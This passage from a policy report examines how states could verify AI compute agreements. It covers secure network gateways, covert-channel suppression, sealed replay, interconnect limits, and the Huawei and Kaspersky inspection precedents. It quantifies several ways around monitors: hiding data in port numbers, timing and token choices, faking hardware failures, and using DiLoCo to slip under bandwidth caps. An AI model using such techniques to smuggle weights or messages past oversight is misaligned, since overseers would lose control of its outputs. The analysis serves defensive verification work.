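Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust, but they take too much computation to cover everything a large cluster does. Sealed replay is practical for checking samples and lets both sides help protect the secrets, though the machines may have to stay in the building permanently.

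Neither method shows that the host declared all its work. Attestation on every chip could show this, but it is the method most vulnerable to a host that can open its own chips. Baker and colleagues recommend combining several largely independent kinds of check.

### How yes-or-no answers leak secrets

All three methods can work like an information barrier and release only a yes or no. A single answer reveals very little, but an inspector who can choose the questions can combine the answers. If a host wants to hide how many operations it spent on a military model, and the inspector knows the number is between zero and 10²⁶, the inspector can first ask whether it is above 5 × 10²⁵. If the answer is no, the next question is whether it is above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Each answer halves the range, so after k questions its width is:

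10²⁶ / 2ᵏ

Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities, so they locate the number to about one part in a million. The host would have revealed its secret by answering them truthfully, even though no single question looked dangerous.

The two sides have to agree on the questions before the checks begin. If the inspector can ask only whether a run exceeded the treaty limit, a compliant host will always give the same answer. An answer that both sides were already 99.9% sure of carries about 0.01 bits of information on average, compared with a full bit when two answers are equally likely.

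The states also have to agree on how often the inspector can request a report. A daily report on whether a cluster had used more than half its capacity could reveal the day a military project began, while a quarterly report would reveal only the quarter. Inspectors could also learn more than intended by subtracting totals. An inspector who learned the total computation of ten clusters, and then of nine of them, could calculate how much the tenth had done.

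The agreement also needs rules for false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a daily test would wrongly flag an honest host three or four times a year. If every alarm let inspectors open the host's records, inspectors would have a reason to make the test too sensitive. Requiring a second failure on a fresh sample would reduce false accusations to about one every 27 years if the two errors were independent. They might not be, because a new chip or software update could make an honest host fail repeatedly. The agreement would need a way to recalibrate the test after such changes.

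News of the first failure should also stay inside the sealed facility until the second test is complete. Song shows that an observer who can try often enough can learn something about a system's hidden values just from whether the system could produce a proof.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need privacy too. But secret test questions are harder to control, because the host cannot check what the evaluator is really asking.

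The design for the Google trial addresses part of this by letting each side hide some of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. That prevents the code from copying the model, but the test result could still reveal a secret. An inspector could write a "safety test" that fails whenever the model recognises the code name of a weapons project. If the inspector deposited a hash of each test in advance and revealed the test once it was no longer in use, the host could discover the abuse, but only after the inspector had learned the answer.

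## Can the two sides manage without a processor both trust?

Most designs so far need at least one processor that both sides trust, and nobody has shown how two rivals could trust the same one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the AI chips alone and monitoring the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Its Secure Gateway Device keeps a fingerprint of everything that passes through them, so an inspector can later ask the host to account for any part of it. Each side supplies processors it trusts and checks the other side's processors through optical fibre.

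The design assumes that a host gains little from secret work until the results leave the building. A host could run a forbidden job on its own chips, but it would then have to get the model or its answers past the gateway.

### Inside the gateway

The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet, so it handles readable messages. It treats outgoing traffic in five steps:

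1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could choose freely. (Data travels in small packets, and the header holds the addressing information.)
2. It holds the packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. A processor that the inspector trusts computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
4. A device that the host controls retransmits the hashes to the inspector at regular times.
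5. Both sides store the hashes, and the host stores the original data.

The first two steps close covert channels, which are hidden ways of sending information through a link that someone is watching. For example, a sender can often choose the port number that identifies a connection. If port 5000 meant 0 and port 5001 meant 1, a sender who opened 1,000 connections a second could pass on about 10 megabytes a day without altering a single message. The gaps between packets and subtle changes in the light that carries them can also hold hidden signals. Receiving the packets and sending them again on a schedule removes most of these signals.

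A hash is 256 bits long however much data goes into it, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the hash or to find other data that produces the same hash. The inspector therefore cannot read the traffic, and the host cannot later swap an incriminating file for an innocent one.

Hashing does not hide short, predictable messages. AI services often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in a standard wrapper. If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, an inspector could hash all 200,000 possible messages and use the results to look up each answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one Bitcoin-mining chip could test every likely sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing 100 packets together.

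To check the host, the inspector picks hashes at random and asks for the matching data, which the host submits for replay in a sealed facility. If the host has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it, regardless of the site's size. But a secret training run could occupy many chips and send out hardly any data, so its share of the records could be much smaller than its share of the computing.

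The host has to keep its data for as long as the inspector may ask for it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs answering users at full speed would require storing at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard disks would cost roughly €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

The gateway cannot simply fill every header field with zeros. Some fields, such as the number that starts the count of data in a connection, have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack the connection. But whoever supplied the random numbers could hide a message in them. The host and inspector therefore generate them together with a coin-flip protocol:

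1. Each side picks a long random number and gives the other a hash of it.
2. Once both have the other's hash, they reveal their numbers.
3. Each side checks that the other's number matches its hash.
4. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ.

If the host's number begins 1011 and the inspector's begins 0110, the result begins 1101. The result is random as long as one side chose its number at random, even if the other chose deliberately. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match. A side that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the refusal would be obvious.

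The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk, and the gateway uses them in order. Both sides know which number should appear in the next header, so both can check that it does.

### Why trust rests on splitting light

A passive optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light in one crosses into the other. It has no software and needs no power. The host puts one on the cable that carries hashes to the inspector to get a copy of everything the inspector's processor sends. Since the host also has the original data, it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the processor sent nothing else.

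The inspector's processor might still hide data in the timing or shape of its light signals, so the host retransmits the hashes with its own equipment. The host could tamper with the hashes while doing so, so the inspector has a splitter on the far side of that equipment and compares the hashes that come out with those that went in.

Neither side has to trust the other's software, because the glass splits the light the same way whatever the software does. Both sides still have to check that each splitter does nothing but split light, but this is far easier than inspecting an AI chip. Cankaya's working draft on a wider verification system suggests examining splitters under a microscope and making them easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

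### How much could still leak

The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's own answers. An inspector who replays a job has to accept small mismatches caused by rounding. A host can exploit this by choosing between tokens that would both pass the check. Cankaya and colleagues take their estimate from an earlier experiment on a model with 30 billion parameters. A token from that model could carry at most about 17 bits, and replay cut the hidden part to less than 0.5% of that, or roughly 0.1 bits per token. For a large cluster, this gives:

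200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 40 megabits a second

A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. In the worst case, where every GPU is busy and the host's accomplices receive every answer, the host could send the model out in about 2.3 days. If the accomplices received 1% of the answers, it would take about 230 days, which is still fast enough to matter.

Deterministic inference would push this leak towards zero. A model run this way always gives the same output for the same input and settings, so the inspector can treat any mismatch as a failure. The host would have to record its software versions, the arrangement of its chips and how many requests it processed together. It also must not choose the random seeds, or it could try different seeds until an answer contained its message.

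Exact replay may slow a model less than once thought. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which makes a leading model deterministic with supposedly little loss of speed. The inspector also may not need the same hardware as the host. Cankaya has reproduced one chip's rounding in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, though the program is not yet optimized for speed.

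With that leak closed, a host could still send out data by faking breakdowns. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would suffer about 96 real hardware failures a day. If the host faked that many and each cut off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to stop would convey about 13 bits each time, or about 1,250 bits a day. Sending out a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 17 million years, but 1,250 bits is enough for a short text message or four encryption keys.

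Cankaya and colleagues expect signals hidden in the opening and closing of connections to be small, but they give no figure. They also rely on the agreement's rules to limit data that nobody can check by replay, such as temperature readings from the chips.

### Secret work that stays in the building

The gateway cannot observe the computation itself. A host could train a forbidden model, store it on disks inside the data centre, and collect it when the host withdrew from the agreement. It could also use the model on site and send out only a brief conclusion. The host could easily send instructions in, because the design does not limit what it can hide in incoming requests.

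The inspector has two indirect defences. If replayed samples suggest that declared work took up nearly all the chips' time, little time was left for anything else. Cankaya's working draft also suggests wiping the machines' memory. The inspector fills it with random data, then demands randomly chosen pieces of that data within a tight deadline. A machine still storing a secret model would not have room for all the random data. Wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for the fast memory and hours for the solid-state disks, so the host would lose some working time. Engineers have only begun to test this.

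The gateway is also useless if the host can get data out another way. The host owns the building and might try radio, sound, the power lines or a smuggled flash drive. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) treats blocking such routes completely as impossible and proposes limiting them to a few kilobits a second. At five kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take more than three years to leak. MIRI estimates that the equipment for shielding, jamming and sensors would cost under 1% of the price of the cluster, not including guards and unannounced inspections. The estimate is based on three weeks of reading, and nobody has tested the defences together.

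People would also have to watch the site. Scher and Thiergart think that joint monitoring of the gates for chips entering or leaving would be possible in under two years, and they cite the START treaty as a precedent. Data centres already have fences and cameras, but inspectors would probably insist on installing their own cameras inside. A military host may find those cameras harder to accept than monitoring at the gates.

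### Power sensors, internal taps and speed limits

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of off-chip monitoring. In one, devices called network taps copy the data that AI chips exchange. In the other, sensors measure a physical quantity, such as electricity use, to estimate the total amount of computing, which the host's declared jobs have to account for.

Internal taps would produce direct evidence of a secret training run, because chips exchange data constantly during training, but they are much harder to install than taps at the edge of a data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that edge taps would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the facility, and internal optical taps about 0.2–1.5%. Internal links carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record random samples. Many connections within a rack are copper, which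 can't be split passively as fibre can. Adapting them would take at least a year and require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters.

Scher and Thiergart proposed a simpler method, which is to cap how fast data moves between groups of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried this on two machines with two GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second therefore separated training from inference, although loading a model at the start also exceeded the limit.

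Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to cheat with DiLoCo, a training method in which the machines compare results only once every 500 steps. This cut the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take about 28 hours to send at the limit. The result is encouraging, but the test used four GPUs, and better methods of this kind could make the limit less effective. The monitoring software also ran on the host's own machines, where a state could tamper with it.

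| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway at the edge | Everything that enters or leaves by cable | Work whose results stay inside |
| Internal taps | Data passing between chips | Work within a group of chips that has no tap |
| Power sensors | Total activity | The kind of work, and anything within the margin of error |
| Speed limits | The amount of data passing between groups | Training within one group, or with very little communication |

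The gateway and the power sensors complement each other best. A secret training run would use electricity even if it sent nothing out, and stolen results would have to pass the gateway even if stealing them used hardly any electricity.

### What engineers have built

Cankaya and colleagues simulated the gateway in Python rather than building it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. They argue that a real gateway could reach that speed because equipment for cleaning, copying and hashing traffic already exists; the German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of fast network taps to record trading. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to produce a demonstration.

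Other engineers have built parts of such a system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 built prototypes with physical network taps. A tap only copies traffic, but the gateway must also clean it and let two rivals check each other. Researchers at Rice University built the most advanced traffic cleaner so far from a reprogrammed network switch, but one owner has to trust it. Cankaya's working draft notes that nobody has yet built one into circuits, which would give an attacker less to exploit.

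Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a site that may provide a more realistic test, with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will attack the monitoring equipment without showing the company its plans, and the company has promised to publish the failures. The site records measurements of the network traffic instead of its full contents, so it will not test the gateway itself. Lucid Computing also cites an assessment by Amodo that work on physical security and on confirming that taps are installed correctly, both of which the gateway depends on, is not on track.

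### Whether the origin of the parts still matters

The gateway removes the need for one chip that both sides trust, because every processor in it has to satisfy only one of them.

| Part | Who has to trust it | How the other side protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Host | The inspector replays random samples of their work |
| Hash processor | Inspector | The host copies its output and recomputes every hash |
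| Device that retransmits the hashes | Host | The inspector compares the hashes before and after |
| Random-number generators | Each side trusts its own | One honest number makes the result random |
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Both inspect them |

China could therefore supply every chip its secrets depend on, and the United States could supply every chip its evidence depends on. This separation goes further than in the split warhead instrument, where the inspector's firmware has to run on the host's hardware.

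Each side still needs chips it trusts. Cankaya's working draft treats any processor as untrusted unless the side relying on it made and assembled it at home. China and the United States can both make and assemble simple chips at home, but a country with no chip industry would have to rely on an ally's chips.

The gateway's processors can be field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), ordinary chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory would not know what the chip was going to do. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing 410 gigabits a second would take about 13% of one $4,000 FPGA. That FPGA is American, so a Chinese buyer would want a Chinese equivalent.

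Replay needs faster processors, but the draft describes a way to check Huawei's work without having to trust Huawei's chips. A small device that the inspector trusts gives an ordinary AI chip the inputs to a job but withholds the answer the host claimed. The AI chip does the calculation, and the device compares the two answers. Because a compromised chip would not have the claimed answer, it would have no way to match a false one.

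A hidden flaw in one side's equipment could still cause trouble. If the host's hashes and the inspector's differ, the cause might be sabotage, a fault or cheating, and the two sides would need an agreed way to find out which. A rigged device could also send out information one bit at a time by failing on purpose, so the draft calls for a limit on the number of faults. The host also has to let a rival's electronics into its data centre, where they process its customers' messages in readable form. It can monitor their output cable closely, but it must also be sure they have no other way to transmit.

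The gateway gives the inspector no power over the host's chips. Because traffic has to pass through the gateway, a failure could cut the data centre off from the outside world, but the host could reconnect the cable. The inspector would know the host had broken the agreement, and the chips would keep running.

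## Can transparency overcome a mechanism's political origin?

The gateway reduces how much each side has to trust the other's hardware. A state might still refuse a device that passed every test, because of who proposed it and what it was first meant to do. Britain spent a decade inspecting Huawei's network equipment, and the United States rejected an offer of outside checks on Kaspersky's antivirus software. Both governments published reasons for their decisions, so readers can tell which fears inspection could have settled.

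### The argument over origin

A buyer who can check a product does not have to trust its maker, and encryption is the best example. In 1997 the American standards agency NIST opened a public competition to replace its encryption standard, DES. Teams from several countries entered 15 designs and tried to break one another's. Two Belgians won, and in 2003 the NSA approved their cipher for American classified information. RISC-V, the open instruction set that OpenTitan and Caliptra use, came from the University of California, Berkeley, yet Chinese chipmakers adopted it widely. The organisation that maintains it moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions.

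A cipher or an instruction set is a written specification, so any state can build products from it at home, and nobody can later withhold or change that state's copy. Even so, China requires its own ciphers for many official uses, and in 2025 it began looking for its own quantum-resistant algorithms instead of simply adopting the American ones.

A state has three reasons to refuse a device even if it finds no fault in it. If it lets foreigners meter its chips, it accepts that they have some say over its computing, even if the meter works as described. It may also come to depend on its rival for spare parts and updates. Finally, the device could still contain a backdoor that inspection missed.

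The last of these can be put into numbers. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a device has a backdoor, and d the chance that the inspection would find it. After a clean inspection, the chance that a backdoor exists is:

P = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Suspicion before the inspection (p) | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |

A product's origin affects p, and transparency affects d. A buyer who starts with 5% doubt needs an inspection that finds about 81% of backdoors to bring that doubt down to 1%, while a buyer who starts at 50% needs one that finds 99%. Transparency can therefore make up for a distrusted origin, but the inspection has to be much better, and each unchecked update brings some of the doubt back. The formula leaves out the first two reasons, because a device with no backdoor could still restrict its host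 or leave it dependent.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned it, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the staff examined. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

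By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff and a new building that Huawei had approved to hold all its source code. That year the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British phone companies.

Staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) could read Huawei's code but could not show that British networks were running it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, Huawei supplied four products so that the centre could try to rebuild the binaries from source. One, a broadband product, had a repeatable build, but no British phone company could install that version. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could give different results from the same code. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. British officials had first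 asked Huawei to fix this kind of problem in 2010.

The board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Its members, including Huawei's executive, agreed the report unanimously. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* recorded that the centre had matched the binaries for eight builds. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei had treated it as a special project rather than a normal result of its build process. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four phone companies, so the centre had to examine each version separately. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* found that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported during 2020, but that its software quality had not improved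 overall.

Huawei argued in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that finding problems showed the arrangement worked. The NCSC agreed, and this is a fair judgement of the centre's skill. But the centre could not make Huawei rebuild its engineering process, and after eight years Britain still did not know whether the centre had inspected the right code. Two states designing a guarantee processor could avoid much of this by requiring reproducible builds and a single version from the start.

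An inspector can also delay giving a manufacturer the full details of a flaw, as the centre did with Huawei in 2019. The centre normally told Huawei about a flaw at the same time as the NCSC and the phone companies, but if the flaw was of national significance, it could withhold the full details while British networks protected themselves. A rival inspecting an AI chip would be tempted to withhold them for much longer.

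### Why Britain removed Huawei

Britain had already limited its use of Huawei for reasons that inspection could not address. In January 2020 it advised phone companies to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit them to 35% of the 5G equipment that connects phones. The NCSC (2020) gave several reasons for counting Huawei among these suppliers, but inspection could measure only one of them, its low engineering quality. The others were Huawei's large market share, American sanctions, cyber attacks by the Chinese state, and a 2017 law under which China could order the company to act against Britain.

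In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from using American technology to design or make chips. The NCSC said Huawei might no longer be able to legally send products and designs to its own evaluation centre, which was part of a company on the American blacklist. It also said Huawei would have to redesign its products, using either other companies' general-purpose processors or new chipmaking tools that contained no American technology. Such tools would normally take decades to develop. The centre would then have to examine the tools as well as the products, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the results.

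On 14 July, the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The legal obstacle was resolved in November 2020, when the centre moved to a new company that was not on the blacklist and continued its work, but the redesigned products remained a problem. Britain let phone companies keep their existing equipment for up to seven years, which suggests that it did not think this equipment contained a Chinese backdoor.

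Official documents may understate the role of politics. CFR, an American think tank, named the sanctions as the first of two apparent causes. In March 2020, 38 Conservative members of parliament had voted against their own government to try to exclude Huawei by the end of 2022.

American export controls badly damaged an inspection arrangement that the United States was not part of, and they could do the same to a shared AI mechanism. If Washington cut off another supplier or design tool, Chinese engineers might have to redesign chips that American inspectors had just approved.

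### Kaspersky's offer and the American ban

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, began its transparency programme in 2017, shortly after the United States ordered federal agencies to remove its software. It opened centres, the first in Zurich, where governments and business customers could read its source code and examine its updates. It also moved the processing of some customers' data to Switzerland.

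In June 2024 the United States banned all sales of Kaspersky's software to Americans. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) based the ban on what Russia could make the company do. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the country's security service, and the company did not dispute this. Its software has full access to the computers it protects, and its engineers could send new instructions at any time. National Law Review also notes the concern that Kaspersky could install malicious software or withhold updates. The bureau said the danger did not depend on how well the software caught viruses.

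American officials had some reason for concern. In 2017, newspapers reported that Russian intelligence had used Kaspersky's software to obtain NSA files from a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said its software had copied the files during an ordinary search for viruses and the company had then deleted them. Reading the source code could not have settled the matter, because antivirus software is supposed to copy suspicious files.

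Kaspersky's *A shield of trust* proposes further checks, including an independent organisation that would review the company's code and updates and report directly to a local regulator. Another reviewer would monitor the data that customers' computers sent back. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), the Commerce Department concluded that no possible safeguard would deal with the technical risks. The department's detailed answer is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge whether it considered the review of updates fairly. Kaspersky (2024) blamed the decision on the political climate and "theoretical concerns".

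Checking every update before release might have caught malicious code, though it would have delayed protection against new viruses. No review could have changed Russian law or forced Kaspersky to keep sending updates.

| Reason for the decision | Case | Could better inspection have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could match the code to the binaries | Huawei | Yes, and the centre eventually did so for eight builds |
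| The software was badly written | Huawei | No. Inspection revealed this, but only Huawei could fix it |
| Sanctions would force a redesign with unknown tools | Huawei | Perhaps, with far more staff and time |
| An update could carry malicious code | Kaspersky | Partly, if someone checked every update first |
| The supplier could withhold updates | Kaspersky | No |
| A hostile government could give the supplier orders | Both | No |

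A Chinese regulator could make almost the same case against Nvidia that the United States made against Kaspersky. Nvidia has to obey American law, its firmware controls the chip, and its engineers write the updates. The bureau that banned Kaspersky also enforces the American chip controls. The argument is weaker against a mechanism that works without updates and cannot send messages the host has not checked. This favours simple, fixed-function devices, even though they are harder to repair.

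### When China is the buyer

Access to the source code of Microsoft Windows did not overcome China's wish to stop depending on an American supplier. Microsoft has let the Chinese government examine the code since 2003, and in 2016 it opened a centre in Beijing for the purpose. But China stopped buying Windows 8 for central government offices in 2014, and purchasing guidelines from December 2023 steer government agencies towards Chinese operating systems and processors. As in the H20 dispute, China's motives combine security with industrial policy.

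China has also restricted foreign chips without publishing its evidence. In May 2023, its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker, citing serious security problems but giving no details.

Chinese policy documents on AI emphasize foreign restrictions and the supply of technology. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, released in October 2023, opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" (*danbian qiangzhi cuoshi*), Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export controls, to hold back other countries' AI. The initiative supports international discussion of AI governance through the United Nations and calls for systems to test and assess AI risks, but it does not propose inspecting chips or data centres. An official committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024,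 lists the loss of foreign chips, software and tools among AI's security risks.

Leading Chinese scientists have been more open to verification. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and several Chinese colleagues joined Western researchers in a statement from Venice. They called for research into ways for states to check one another's claims about AI safety, with international teams developing and testing the methods. The Chinese scientists were speaking for themselves, and supporting such research is very different from accepting American mechanisms in Chinese chips. But their statement is compatible with the official documents, because a Chinese government could object to American control over its chips and still want a way to check American laboratories.

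### What might change the politics

If both countries' chips carried the same device, China would no longer be giving the United States a right without getting the same right in return. The monitoring network of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty works roughly this way. Stations in the United States, Russia and China follow common standards, sign their data digitally and send them to a centre that shares them with all member states. China hosts about a dozen of the network's facilities, although neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty. These stations are easier to accept than a device in a data centre because they record vibrations and airborne particles, not the host's computations.

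A mechanism can contain a backdoor even if the state that designed it uses it too. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number method suspected of containing a backdoor, was an American government standard, so American agencies could also use it. The designer risks little by installing a weakness at home if no one else can exploit it.

Equal rules can also have unequal effects. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, China has about one in 18 of the world's frontier AI chips. If both sides inspected the same share of chips, the United States would have to open far more of its data centres. If both froze their computing power at present levels, China would stay behind.

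**Separation from export enforcement.** A mechanism for an agreement could have its own firmware and keys, and a law could forbid American export officials from using its reports. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, supplies evidence for those officials' audits, and the Chip Security Act would strengthen the link between chip mechanisms and enforcement. Even if the United States passed a law separating the two, China would have reason to doubt it. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that United Nations inspectors used for remote monitoring in Iraq. A technical barrier, such as a device that cannot report a chip's location, would be more convincing.

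China helped shape the inspection rules in the test ban treaty. It wanted inspections on a state's territory to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, while the United States wanted approval to be easier. They settled on 30 votes, and China signed the treaty in September 1996. An open design like FlexHEG's would, on its own, only let China check decisions that others had made. If Chinese engineers shared in those decisions from the beginning, they could remove a function they objected to instead of finding it later in an inspection. Beijing would also find it harder to call the result an American device.

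Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that states could receive subsidised access to advanced AI in return for agreeing not to develop it themselves. That might appeal to a country with no leading AI companies, but China has several and would probably want advanced chips or the equipment to make them instead.

If the United States offered China chips each year in return for compliance, it could stop deliveries during an unrelated dispute, and the agreement would start to look like the licensing scheme that China already fears. A single delivery before inspections began would leave less room for pressure, but also give China less reason to stay in the agreement later. Trading information is safer. Vice President Vance has said he does not know whether the United States would pause AI development, partly because China might not pause too. China faces the same uncertainty about the United States,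 so each would gain something from the other's reports even without chip deliveries.

### The US-China talks of 2026

On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that China and the United States warn each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent described the proposal as a communication channel, not a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue.

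The exclusion helps the prospects for shared mechanisms by keeping talks about AI risks separate from export enforcement, but it also hurts them by removing the most obvious thing the United States could offer in return.

China accepted the channel at Xi Jinping's summit with Donald Trump in Washington later that week. The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular working contacts suggested an effort to make relations more durable.

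The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with China, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the English version of the Chinese government's announcement kept "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An international body that certified chips or held a deciding key would be hard to reconcile with that position.

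Each government decides what to report through the channel, so the channel does not provide verification. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their nuclear hotline in 1963 and first let inspectors into each other's missile sites under the INF Treaty of 1987.

On 10 November Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes reported two days later that the two governments also planned to share good practice in testing models. A week after Bessent's speech the talks were still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

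Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. On 20 November Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This went further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new pledge will work. Chip-level mechanisms could do little to verify compliance, since a record of a chip's computations does not show whether an officer considered the AI's answer or simply approved it.

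Of the subjects on the agenda, testing models before release is the closest to verification. If American and Chinese researchers developed tests together, inspectors could later run them on secret models in a sealed facility. The researchers could begin with public models, so neither country would have to open its data centres or change its chips.
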